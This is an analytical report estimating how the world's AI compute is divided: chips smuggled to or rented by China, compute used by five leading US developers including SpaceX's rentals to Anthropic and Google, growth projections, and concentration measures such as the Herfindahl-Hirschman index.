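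Epoch AI then lowers the total because some allegations are false or exaggerated, and raises it because investigators miss most smuggling. Nobody knows what share they detect. Epoch AI's median assumption is about 25 per cent, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion (25 per cent) and corporate fraud (33 per cent). The resulting median estimate is 530,000 H100e, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

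Working backwards shows how much depends on the detection rate. If 530,000 H100e is the true total and investigators found a quarter of it, they found about 130,000 that really reached China, or less than half of the amount alleged. The same 130,000 would imply very different totals at other detection rates:

130,000 ÷ 10% = 1.3 million

130,000 ÷ 80% = 163,000

These two results nearly reproduce Epoch AI's whole interval, so better evidence on the individual cases would narrow it only a little.

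The resale estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells, so it doesn't need a detection rate. Selling these chips isn't illegal there, so sellers can advertise. The *Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 distributors in 2024, and the *New York Times* found nearly 100 shops that claimed to have the chips. Sales per seller are much less certain. One seller told the *New York Times* that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, while another described a single order for 2,000. Epoch AI puts a seller's annual sales at between 204 and 12,000 chips, and allows for more during the months in 2025 when Chinese companies couldn't buy the H20. It also assumes that about 82 per cent of smuggled chips pass through sellers that a journalist could find.

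For example, 75 vendors each selling 1,600 chips a year would sell 120,000 in total. Dividing by 0.82 to include private deals gives 146,000. Epoch AI's full calculation for 2024 and 2025 has a median of 700,000 H100e and an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million. The upper end is high because a few very large vendors could dominate the market.

### Combining the two estimates

In each run of the simulation, Epoch AI takes a weighted average of one diversion result and one resale result, with more weight on diversion because indictments give specific quantities. The combined median is 660,000 H100e, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would have been about 3 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

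The combined median is higher than the two separate medians would suggest, because both distributions have a long upper tail and in many runs one very high result pulls up the average. An equal average of the separate medians would be 615,000, and the extra weight on diversion should make it lower still. Averaging also narrows the interval, since a low result from one estimate often offsets a high one from the other. This narrowing is reasonable only if the errors in the two estimates are unrelated. The estimates share some reporting and several cases, so the interval is probably a little too narrow.

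Two earlier estimates are lower. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, developed the vendor model that Epoch AI adapted. Its researchers also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. Among listings that gave a quantity, those for servers offered about 1,200 chips on average and those for separate cards about 400. Together the listings implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, although sellers may exaggerate or advertise the same chips twice. ChinaTalk took CNAS's figure for 2024 and added its own simulation for 2025.

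| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100e | 90% confidence interval (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 | 103,000 | 13,000–599,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 | 159,000 | 64,000–419,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 216,000 | 312,000 | 176,000–565,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 280,000 | 480,000 | 189,000–1,289,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2024–2025 | 378,000 | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | 2024–2025 | 466,000 | 663,000 | 294,000–1.6 million |

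For 2025, Epoch AI counts 30 per cent more chips than ChinaTalk and assumes the average chip is about 19 per cent more powerful, because it thinks half were Blackwells. Multiplied together, these differences account for the whole 54 per cent gap between the two estimates. The *Financial Times* found that the B200, a Blackwell chip, was the most sought-after and most widely available chip on the Chinese black market in mid-2025, which supports Epoch AI's assumption.

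ChinaTalk's total may also contain a small conversion error. It counts CNAS's chips as 140,000 H100e, but about a third of them were A100s, each equivalent to 0.32 H100e. Using CNAS's mix of chips would reduce the total by about 37,000 H100e.

New evidence can change these estimates substantially. The Supermicro indictment raised ChinaTalk's median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e. Epoch AI's estimate includes that case, so I expect it to be the better one, but another indictment of the same size could change it just as much.

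### The Malaysian trade gap

Trade records provide a separate check. China recorded $3.8 billion in server trade with Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

Smugglers have a reason to create this kind of mismatch. Hiding a shipment from Malaysian customs helps conceal a breach of US rules, but the buyer in China, where selling the chips is legal, can declare them truthfully. In June 2026, Malaysian customs officers found 72 servers with AI chips worth about $13 million in the free trade zone at Kuala Lumpur's airport, according to The Next Web's *Malaysia intercepts $13M AI chip shipment bound for re-export* (2026). The paperwork described them as ordinary computer parts. Filling the gap would take about 250 shipments of that value.

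The missing $3.2 billion would represent about 173,000 H100e if it consisted entirely of GB200 racks, or 128,000 if it was spent on H100s at $25,000 each. The H100 figure would be somewhat lower after subtracting the cost of the rest of the server. The gap could therefore account for between a fifth and a quarter of Epoch AI's smuggling estimate.

Part of the discrepancy has innocent explanations. Importing countries usually record where goods were made, while exporting countries record where they are sent, so a Malaysian server that travels through Hong Kong could appear in China's figures for Malaysia but not in Malaysia's figures for China. Some of the servers may also contain no AI chips. But this check can't detect chips that smugglers send by other routes or misdescribe to customs in both countries. The discrepancy makes large-scale smuggling more believable, but it shouldn't be added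 to the 660,000 H100e, which probably includes many of the same chips.

### Chips rented abroad

Chinese companies can rent Nvidia chips in other countries instead of smuggling them or using Huawei's. In one deal, according to Carnegie Endowment (2026), Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, or about 35,000 H100e. Many of the rental contracts in Southeast Asia reserve capacity for five to seven years.

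ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies had access to about 1.03 million H100e abroad (range 600,000 to 1.8 million), which would make rental their largest source of compute. Zakaria's simulation uses a range for each known or suspected cluster, then applies a multiplier to account for undiscovered ones. The biggest uncertainty is how much ByteDance rents from Oracle in Johor, Malaysia. Zakaria asked all four major American cloud companies what share of their compute served Chinese customers, and none would tell him.

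*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) uses Epoch AI's ownership data to set an upper limit on the US compute China rents through the cloud. Of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, about 16 million belonged to companies that might rent them out. Subtracting the compute that American frontier developers use leaves 11 million, and removing other chips not for rent leaves about 9 million. The lower limit, 670,000 H100e, comes from deals that journalists and companies have reported.

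The upper limit is not a serious estimate of Chinese use, because it would require Chinese companies to rent every available chip in the world except those left for the American frontier developers. King also thinks the true figure is probably near 670,000. ChinaTalk's estimate of 1.03 million is higher mainly because ChinaTalk tries to include undiscovered deals, which surely exist. Reaching 1.03 million would take about thirty deals the size of Tencent's, or a few clusters as large as the largest in Johor.

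Chinese developers seem able to use rented chips overseas for large training runs. Carnegie Endowment reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models in Southeast Asian data centres. ChinaTalk suggests that delays in sending data over long distances prevent such training, but this seems wrong because the chips in a cluster have to exchange data quickly with one another, not with the developers in China. A reader of ChinaTalk's article suggests a more plausible obstacle, China's restrictions on sending its users' data abroad.

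### Working backwards from demand

Instead of counting chips, a researcher can estimate how much work Chinese AI systems do and how many chips that work needs. The demand-side half of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, by Nick Corvino, does this in four steps:

1. Running all of China's chatbots, business services, recommendation systems, video generators and surveillance takes about 237,000 H100e working without a break.
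2. Chips in service are busy only about 55 per cent of the time, so inference needs 237,000 ÷ 0.55 = 431,000 H100e.
3. Training takes about 298 million H100e-hours a year. If training clusters run for four months a year at 80 per cent utilisation, each H100e provides 2,336 hours, so training needs another 128,000.
4. These add up to about 558,000 H100e. Corvino assumes that only 20 per cent of all the chips China has bought are in use at any moment, and 558,000 ÷ 0.2 = 2.8 million.

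Zakaria's count of chips also comes to 2.8 million, and the two writers compared results only after finishing. But the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the last step of Corvino's demand-side estimate multiplies the result by five, on the assumption that only 20 per cent of the chips are in use. That share is very uncertain, since Corvino bases it on conversations and other people's estimates. At 30 per cent the estimate would be 1.9 million chips, and at 10 per cent it would be 5.6 million.

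That step also seems to count some idle chips twice. The 558,000 H100e already includes inference chips waiting for requests and training clusters standing idle between runs. The chips at work would be 237,000 for inference plus an average of 34,000 for training (298 million hours ÷ 8,760 hours in a year), or 271,000 in total. Dividing that by 20 per cent gives about 1.4 million H100e, half of Corvino's result. The demand-side method is therefore compatible with almost any of the published estimates and gives little support to any particular one.

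### The low, central and high cases

The central estimate of the compute in China at the end of 2025 is the 1.2 million H100e it had imported legally or made, plus Epoch AI's median for smuggling:

1.2 million + 0.66 million = 1.86 million H100e

1.86 million ÷ 20 million = 9.3 per cent

The world total doesn't change, because the smuggled chips are already counted in Nvidia's sales. They are only reassigned from the unidentified owners to China. The 20 million leaves out the smaller Chinese designers, but adding their 0.2 million would lower China's share by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

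The low and high cases use the ends of Epoch AI's interval for smuggling and ChinaTalk's range for rental.

| Case | Legal or home-made | Smuggled | Total in China | Share | Rented abroad | Total available | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.2 million | 0.29 million | 1.49 million | 7% | 0.6 million | 2.09 million | 10% |
| Central | 1.2 million | 0.66 million | 1.86 million | 9% | 1.03 million | 2.89 million | 14% |
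| High | 1.2 million | 1.6 million | 2.8 million | 14% | 1.8 million | 4.6 million | 23% |

The low and high totals that include rental are fairly extreme, because smuggling and rental would both have to be at the same end of their ranges. Smuggling and rental might well move in opposite directions, since a company that can rent Blackwells legally has less need to buy smuggled ones. In the high case, smuggled chips would make up 57 per cent of all the compute in China.

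Another figure comes only from a reader's comment on ChinaTalk's article, which says a Chinese government speech put China's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. The figure more likely counts 16-bit operations than 8-bit ones, because an 8-bit count would equal only 0.8 million H100s, less than China is known to have bought and made. A 16-bit count would equal about 1.6 million H100s, which is between the legal total and the central estimate.

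Epoch AI's 10 per cent figure covers a later period, up to about mid-2026, when the world total was roughly 31 million H100e. If Huawei delivered half of its expected 2026 output in the first half of the year (0.44 million), other Chinese designers added a quarter as much (0.11 million), and smuggling continued at its 2025 rate (0.24 million), China would have had about 2.65 million H100e, or 8.5 per cent of the world total. Without any smuggled chips, it would have had 1.75 million, or less than 6 per cent. The 10 per cent figure is therefore hard to explain unless it includes many smuggled chips. It could include them, because Chinese customs would record those that buyers declare.

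China's share is probably falling even though its compute is growing. If the same rates continue for all of 2026, China will have about 3.5 million H100e at the end of the year, including the licensed H200s. If the world's stock keeps growing by a factor of 2.6 a year, it will be about 50 million H100e by then, and China will have 7 per cent of it. To keep its share at 9.3 per cent, China would have to add another 1.1 million H100e, which is more than Huawei's output for the year.

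## Estimating who uses rented compute

OpenAI owned almost none of the world's AI chips at the end of 2025, but it probably used at least a tenth of those that were running. Counting by owner credits that compute to Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave and other cloud companies. It also overstates Google DeepMind's compute, because Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute but DeepMind could use only part of it.

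Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026), a dataset published in September, estimates how much compute five American developers use for research, training and inference, whoever owns the chips. It counts chips as used if they are running and available to the developer, even if some are idle. Epoch AI thinks these five had the most compute of any developers in 2025, but it knows little about the model-building teams inside Microsoft and Amazon, which could also be large, and it hasn't yet covered Chinese developers.

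The evidence differs for each developer. OpenAI has disclosed how much electrical power it has, and SpaceXAI's main sites are well documented. For Anthropic, Epoch AI combines a rival's estimate with reported spending and known data centres. For Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs, Epoch AI has to guess how each parent company divides its chips.

### From OpenAI's gigawatts to H100-equivalents

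In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar (January 2026), described the company's growth. The Decoder's *OpenAI says it could have grown even faster* lists the compute capacity figures as 0.2 gigawatts in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and 1.9 in 2025. OpenAI published them to argue that more compute brings more revenue, so it had some reason to define capacity generously.

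To convert electrical power into computing power, Epoch AI needs to know which chips OpenAI uses. It assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia sold outside China shortly before, and that OpenAI kept its older chips because it rents on multi-year contracts. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives the power needed per chip, including power for the rest of the server and the network.

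| Chip | IT power per chip | H100e per chip | H100e per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 926 watts | 0.32 | 345 |
| H100 or H200 | 1,453 watts | 1 | 688 |
| GB200 | 2,090 watts | 2.53 | 1,211 |

At the end of 2025 the model has OpenAI using about 1.48 Hopper chips (H100s and H200s) for every Blackwell. Leaving out the few A100s and treating every Blackwell as a GB200, the calculation is:

power for 1.48 Hoppers and one Blackwell = 1.48 × 1,453 + 2,090 = 4,240 watts

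computing power of the same chips = 1.48 + 2.53 = 4.01 H100e

4.01 H100e ÷ 4,240 watts = about 945 H100e per megawatt

1,900 megawatts × 945 = 1.80 million H100e

Epoch AI's full simulation has a slightly lower median, 1.74 million H100e, presumably because it includes the A100s. The 90% confidence interval is 1.25 million to 2.19 million. Uncertainty about the chip mix could account for most of that range, since 1,900 megawatts would power 1.31 million H100e if every chip were a Hopper and 2.30 million if every chip were a GB200.

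Epoch AI also allows a 10 per cent chance that OpenAI's figures include cooling and other building loads, in which case OpenAI might have had only just over 1 million H100e. Epoch AI considers this unlikely, partly because technology companies usually quote IT power and partly because such a low total would be hard to reconcile with OpenAI's spending.

OpenAI reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. Dividing the 2025 total by a rental price would give OpenAI's average compute over the year, which was much lower than its compute in December. If spending grew smoothly by a factor of 2.4 a year, it had reached a rate of about $24.5 billion a year by the end of 2025. At $1.70 for each H100e-hour, that would rent:

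$24.5 billion ÷ ($1.70 × 8,760 hours) = 1.65 million H100e

Epoch AI's spending model gives a median estimate of 1.64 million H100e. Surveys by SemiAnalysis suggest that long contracts cost $1.30 to $1.60 per H100e-hour in August 2025, and using those prices would raise the estimate to between 1.75 million and 2.15 million. The power and spending estimates use different sources, so their agreement is good evidence that the total is roughly right. They agree less well for the end of 2024, when the power model gives 384,000 H100e and the spending model gives 506,000.

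The power figures are too coarse to show exactly how fast OpenAI grew in 2024. Because they are rounded to one decimal place, the growth from 0.2 to 0.6 gigawatts could have been anywhere from 2.2-fold to 4.3-fold. The Information reported a more precise starting point of 230 megawatts, which implies growth of about 2.6 times. It also reported that OpenAI expected to finish 2025 with about 2.4 gigawatts. Using that plan as an estimate would have overstated OpenAI's capacity by 26 per cent.

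### Anthropic and SpaceXAI

The main figure for Anthropic comes from its biggest rival. A memo that OpenAI wrote for its investors put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI gives this estimate a wide margin of error, with a median of 1,377 megawatts, and assumes that Amazon's Trainium2 chips used about 52 per cent of the power. Trainium2 provides about 754 H100e per megawatt, while Anthropic's Nvidia chips and TPUs provide about 977:

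52% × 754 + 48% × 977 = 861 H100e per megawatt

1,377 megawatts × 861 = 1.19 million H100e

The Trainium share matters surprisingly little. Raising it from 20 to 80 per cent lowers the estimate from 1.3 million to 1.11 million.

Evidence from known sites supports a total of this size. Amazon's campus in Indiana had about 470,000 H100e for Anthropic at the end of 2025, and a site in Mississippi that Anthropic probably also used had about 200,000. Anthropic also rented Nvidia chips and TPUs elsewhere.

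Anthropic's spending suggests that it has less compute than Epoch AI estimates. It reportedly paid $6.8 billion for cloud computing in 2025, 42 per cent of OpenAI's bill, but Epoch AI estimates that it has 68 per cent as much compute as OpenAI. If both companies' spending followed the same pattern over the year, Anthropic must have paid about 40 per cent less per H100e. That is possible, because Trainium chips and TPUs are much cheaper than Nvidia's chips. Anthropic may also have added most of its capacity late in the year, which would have added little to the annual bill.

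SpaceXAI's compute is easier to estimate. Its two Colossus sites had about 554,000 H100e at the end of 2025, and adding about 61,000 for smaller sites and rented compute gives 615,000. The documentation has a slightly higher median of 635,000, from a model that includes a one-in-three chance that part of Colossus 2's second phase was already running.

### Splitting Google's and Meta's chips

Google's chief financial officer has said that about half of the company's machine-learning compute served its cloud business in 2025. The other, internal half doesn't measure DeepMind's share, because it also includes advertising, search, maps and translation, while most of the computing that runs DeepMind's Gemini models for business customers is counted under cloud.

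Epoch AI starts with the roughly 5 million H100e that Google owned and assumes that 69 per cent, or 3.42 million, were running. It then estimates that DeepMind's work used 35 per cent of the cloud half and 57 per cent of the internal half:

50% × 35% + 50% × 57% = 46%

3.42 million × 46% = 1.57 million H100e

The full model gives 1.58 million. The 35 per cent reflects Epoch AI's view that Google sold less AI to businesses than Anthropic or OpenAI did, so Gemini probably needed less than 1 million H100e for those customers. The 57 per cent rests partly on the accounts of Alphabet, Google's parent company, which spent $16.8 billion in 2025 on a category that is mainly shared AI research. That is not far below the $19 billion OpenAI spent on research and development. DeepMind also pays less for computing because it uses Google's own chips and doesn't pay a cloud company's profit margin.

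But these figures are very uncertain. SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepMind's training used about 40 per cent of Google's compute. If half went to the cloud business, only 10 per cent would be left for everything else Google does internally, including the Gemini chatbot and advertising. At least one of the two figures must be wrong or use a different definition.

DeepMind's rank depends on its share of Google's running compute. A 51 per cent share would have matched OpenAI's 1.74 million H100e, and Epoch AI thinks the share could plausibly be anywhere from 32 to 67 per cent. OpenAI has a narrow estimated lead, but the odds that it had more compute than DeepMind are close to even.

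Meta uses its chips to choose the posts and advertisements people see on Facebook and Instagram, as well as to train and run language models. Epoch AI estimates that Meta had 1.72 million H100e running and that its frontier division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, used about 52 per cent of that. Rented chips may have added 91,000 H100e.

Meta said early in 2025 that most of its capital spending that year would support its core business. This is weak evidence for a low share, because core spending includes things other than AI. Suppose 70 per cent of capital spending went on AI and 51 per cent on the core business. If all 30 per cent of the non-AI spending were core, only 21 per cent would be left for recommendation systems, less than a third of the AI budget. Epoch AI relies instead on analysts' estimates that the split was about even, and some of those were passing remarks on a podcast.

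### The five developers' share

The table uses Epoch AI's estimates for December 2025. The last two columns compare them with the two totals for operational compute, one of which assumes that installing a chip takes one quarter and the other two quarters.

| Developer | H100e used | 90% confidence interval | Share of 16 million | Share of 12 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% | 15% |
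| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% | 13% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% | 10% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% | 8% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% | 5% |
| Total | 6.13 million | | 38% | 51% |

The 51 per cent is a little too high, because a two-quarter delay would also reduce the number of chips Google and Meta had running, and so the amount of compute their AI divisions could use. At the low end of Epoch AI's range for the share of each company's chips in operation, which roughly corresponds to a two-quarter delay, DeepMind would have about 1.26 million H100e and Meta's division 0.83 million. The five would then have 5.6 million of the 12 million, or 47 per cent.

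These developers probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI hasn't tried to break down the rest, but it likely includes compute for recommendation systems, smaller developers of language models, companies running freely downloadable models, and AI for images, video, biology and robotics.

### Models on a cloud company's own chips

A customer can use OpenAI's models through OpenAI or through Microsoft, which runs them on its own chips. Epoch AI leaves Microsoft's compute for these customers out of OpenAI's total. OpenAI doesn't pay for those chips and can't move them to research. It received 20 per cent of Microsoft's revenue from these customers until April 2026 and has received none since.

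Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Anthropic's models in a similar way, but in this case Anthropic pays for the compute, records all the revenue as its own and gives the cloud companies a share. Epoch AI therefore includes this compute in Anthropic's total.

Cloud companies received $360 million from Anthropic in 2025 as their share of the revenue from selling its models. If that share was 20 to 40 per cent, customers paid between $0.9 billion and $1.8 billion for these models, out of Anthropic's total revenue of $4.5 billion. Epoch AI estimates roughly $1 billion. Since research and training took most of Anthropic's compute that year, models sold through cloud companies probably used about 10 per cent of its compute.

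For OpenAI, the figure could be up to 25 per cent of its own fleet. Following the two companies' accounts therefore makes Anthropic look larger relative to OpenAI than applying a single rule to both would.

| Rule | OpenAI | Anthropic | Anthropic relative to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow each company's accounts | 1.74 million | 1.19 million | 68% |
| Leave out cloud-hosted models for both | 1.74 million | 1.07 million | 61% |
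| Include them for both, at the high estimate | 2.18 million | 1.19 million | 55% |

Leaving these chips out is better for judging which company could train the larger model, because neither company can reassign them at will, but they should be included when measuring how much of the world's compute runs each company's models.

### SpaceX rents out Colossus

SpaceX used nearly all of its compute for its own models until May 2026, when it agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 to Anthropic. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had trouble connecting the site to its other data centres because of mismatched chips and delays in sending data. The deal soon grew to include part of Colossus 2. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reported a price of $1.25 billion a month through May 2029.

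In October Anthropic disclosed a much larger arrangement with SpaceX, which *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares with SpaceX's earlier filings. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $120.5 billion in total, at about $3.1 billion a month once it has all the capacity, which it expects in December. Google also began renting about 110,000 chips from SpaceX in October. It pays $920 million a month and can end the deal on 90 days' notice from 2027, according to *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute* (Kowalski, 2026).

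Neither Anthropic nor SpaceX has published the number of chips in the October deal, but prices allow a rough estimate. The June terms covered about 325,000 chips. If these were the 230,000 at Colossus 1 and 95,000 Blackwells at Colossus 2, they provided about 516,000 H100e at $2,420 a month per H100e. Google's 110,000 chips, if they are Blackwells, provide about 278,000 H100e at $3,310 a month per H100e. At these prices, $3.1 billion a month would rent between 0.94 million and 1.28 million H100e.

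| Compute at Colossus 1 and 2 | H100e |
|---|---|
| Owned by SpaceX, end of November 2026 | 1.75 million |
| Rented to Anthropic at full delivery | 0.94–1.28 million |
| Rented to Google | 0.28 million |
| Left for SpaceXAI and smaller tenants | 0.19–0.53 million |

SpaceXAI, SpaceX's own AI developer, could use about 0.55 million H100e at these sites at the end of 2025. SpaceX's holdings there have since tripled, but SpaceXAI may now have less compute than it did then. The estimate is rough because Anthropic's newer capacity may be priced differently and SpaceX is still building. 凤凰网's *马斯克回应Anthropic或不续租SpaceX算力* (2026), a Chinese news report, puts SpaceX's capacity at 1.7 gigawatts at the end of September, with 2.5 to 3 gigawatts expected by the end of the year.

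A count by user has to assign rented compute to whoever ultimately uses it. Google rents chips from SpaceX and rents other chips to Anthropic and Meta. Adding the Colossus chips to both SpaceXAI's total and Anthropic's would count them twice. Counting all the chips Google owns or rents from others toward its total would include compute that its customers use.

### What a tenant controls

While the contract lasts, a tenant can use the hardware much as an owner would. It can switch chips between training and serving customers as it likes, though it usually can't sell or move them.

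How much security this provides depends on the contract. Under the October terms, either SpaceX or Anthropic can end each agreement with 90 days' notice after an initial period. That period ends in January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for the other, so SpaceX could take back the first batch of chips by early April and the rest by the end of May. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, wrote in May that SpaceX, not Anthropic, had asked for the short term. SpaceX told the US securities regulator that it could easily find other customers for the capacity or use it for its own models.

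SpaceX received about $5.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026 from a customer that Bloomberg identified as Anthropic. Epoch AI's Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure that quarter at nearly $10 billion. About half of that spending therefore went to a supplier that will soon be able to end the deal on three months' notice. SpaceX provided a smaller share of Anthropic's computing power, since it charges much more per H100e than long cloud contracts usually cost.

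SpaceX would also lose income if the rentals ended. Udinmwen (2026), in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*, reports that the company now makes more than half its money from them. Reports in November suggested that Anthropic could stop renting after mid-2027. Musk replied that SpaceX would gladly take the capacity back but that the opposite might happen.

Anthropic's other contracts last longer. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, found that Anthropic must pay Google at least $121.3 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft about $45 billion, even if it doesn't use the capacity. But these commitments don't guarantee that the data centres will open on time. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*, counts $213.8 billion of commitments that carry termination rights or depend on a supplier's financing, buildings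 or permits. Anthropic expects only $4.3 billion of these by the end of September 2027, four months after it could lose all the SpaceX capacity.

People outside the contract can also interrupt the supply by getting the data center's power cut off, even if the tenant has years left on it. In July 2026, 钛媒体's *SpaceX旗下Colossus数据中心遭关停令，450亿美元协议面临风险* reported on a lawsuit seeking to shut down the gas turbines that power Colossus 2, on the grounds that SpaceX was running them without the required permits.

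The two large tenants, OpenAI and Anthropic, are both trying to get more control over the compute they use. OpenAI writes in *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* that it relies on partners where they help it move faster and seeks direct control where a closer fit between the parts improves the whole system. Anthropic plans to set up its own data centres (Forlini 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*), but it is still far from being a large owner. It spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, while it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started (Global Data Center Hub 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*).

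### Growth in 2026

Epoch AI has no formal estimate of developers' compute for 2026, but Anthropic's third-quarter spending allows a rough one. At the June price, $5.0 billion would rent about 0.7 million H100e from SpaceX for three months. If the other $5 billion or so went to cheaper contracts at $1.20 to $1.50 per H100e-hour, it would rent another 1.5 million to 1.9 million. Anthropic would then have used 2.2 million to 2.6 million H100e on average that quarter, roughly twice its total at the end of 2025. World operational compute was about 27 million H100e at the time, so Anthropic's share would have risen from about 7 per cent to between 8 and 10 per cent.

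OpenAI expected to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026) reports that its planned compute spending for the coming years rose from about $600 billion in February to $856 billion in July. *TensorWave OpenAI deal* (Dina, 2026) reports that OpenAI contracted in November for 457 megawatts of AMD chips over six years. That is about a quarter of its total capacity at the end of 2025.

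Other deals are too early to count. In April, OpenAI announced that it had already passed its target of securing 10 gigawatts in the United States by 2029 (*Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age*, 2026). In August, it leased a campus planned for another 10 gigawatts, according to Deutscher's *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (2026).

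In May, Epoch AI cited some outside forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic would each have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026. At about 1,000 H100e per megawatt, they would together have 10 million to 12 million H100e, or 26 to 31 per cent of the roughly 39 million likely to be running by then. Anthropic's spending in the third quarter suggests that it had less than half of its forecast capacity, so it would need to more than double its capacity in the last few months of the year to meet the forecast.

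### If two developers keep outgrowing the world

OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 18 per cent of operational compute at the end of 2025, assuming a one-quarter installation delay. Epoch AI offers a simple illustration of what could follow. Suppose two developers start with 20 per cent and quadruple their compute every year, while the world total triples. Their share after *t* years is:

share = 20% × (4 ÷ 3)^*t*

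This gives the two developers a combined 41 per cent after 2.5 years and 84 per cent after five, which Epoch AI rounds to 40 and 80. They would still be separate companies, so if they were equal in size, each would have about 20 per cent after 2.5 years.

AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, an earlier projection, gave the two or three largest developers a 15 to 20 per cent share. If that means 15 to 20 per cent each, it is close to Epoch AI's illustration, in which two equal developers each have 18 per cent after two years.

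Small changes to the growth rates make a big difference. Li found that world compute grew by a factor of 2.6 in the year to mid-2026, not 3. Josh You found that OpenAI's compute spending was tripling each year and Anthropic's was quadrupling.

| Two developers' annual growth | World's annual growth | Share after 2.5 years | Share after 5 years | Time to reach 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 3-fold | 41% | 84% | 5.6 years |
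| 4-fold | 2.6-fold | 59% | Impossible | 3.7 years |
| 3-fold | 2.6-fold | 29% | 41% | 11 years |

The last row may match recent experience better than the first. Anthropic's spending has grown fourfold, but it has paid SpaceX high prices, so its computing power has probably grown more slowly. OpenAI's internal forecast of "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027 also implies a slowdown. If that means 12 gigawatts, its power capacity would grow 2.5-fold a year, compared with about threefold in 2024 and 2025. More efficient chips would raise growth in computing power to perhaps 3.3-fold a year.

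The projection also assumes that the two developers can keep taking a larger share of each year's new chips. They would need 30 per cent of the compute the world added in the first year and 95 per cent in the fifth, leaving almost nothing for Google, Meta, China and everybody else. Owners with their own models could refuse to rent out that much, and companies that already have long contracts wouldn't have to give up their capacity. Rental prices would rise, as they did by about 30 per cent in early 2026, and the developers' revenue would have to grow fast enough to pay them.

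Once the two companies used most of the world's chips, their compute couldn't grow faster than the world's for long, even if they had unlimited revenue. To keep quadrupling their compute, they would need world chip production to grow nearly as fast. Epoch AI calculates that this would require investment in AI chips and data centres to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, and thinks this would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

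## Turning shares into a measure of concentration

At the end of 2025, Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute and OpenAI used about a tenth of what was running. The United States hosts nearly three quarters of the total. Lists of owners, countries and developers are hard to compare, so economists condense each into a single number.

### Three measures

The simplest measure is the concentration ratio, the combined share of the largest one or few holders. The 71 per cent that Epoch AI attributes to the five hyperscalers is a five-holder ratio. A concentration ratio requires no information about small holders, but it doesn't show how the leaders divide their share. The five-holder ratio would be 71 per cent whether five companies held 14.2 per cent each or one held 67 per cent and the other four held 1 per cent each.

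The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) distinguishes these cases by squaring each holder's percentage share and adding the results:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and a market with many tiny holders scores close to zero. The five equal companies contribute 1,008 points, while the unequal five contribute 4,493. Squaring the shares makes large holders dominate the result. A company with 25 per cent adds 625 points, while one with 5 per cent adds 25.

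The third measure is the effective number of holders, 10,000 ÷ HHI. It is the number of equal-sized holders that would produce the same HHI, so an HHI of 2,500 corresponds to four equal-sized holders. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, credits this interpretation to a 1969 work by Adelman.

### Legal thresholds

Competition authorities use the HHI mainly to judge mergers. The US Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, part of the merger guidelines that it shares with the Federal Trade Commission, describes a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Five equal companies score 2,000 and six score 1,667, so the threshold falls between them. The two agencies presume that a merger harms competition if it raises the HHI by more than 100 points and either of these is true:

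- the market's HHI after the merger is above 1,800
- the merged company has more than 30 per cent of the market

For companies with shares of *a* and *b* per cent, the increase is:

(a + b)² − a² − b² = 2ab

The merging companies can rebut the presumption. The guidelines also don't bind courts (Congressional Research Service, 2024). The 1,800 threshold dates from 1982. The agencies raised it to 2,500 in 2010 and returned it to 1,800 in 2023.

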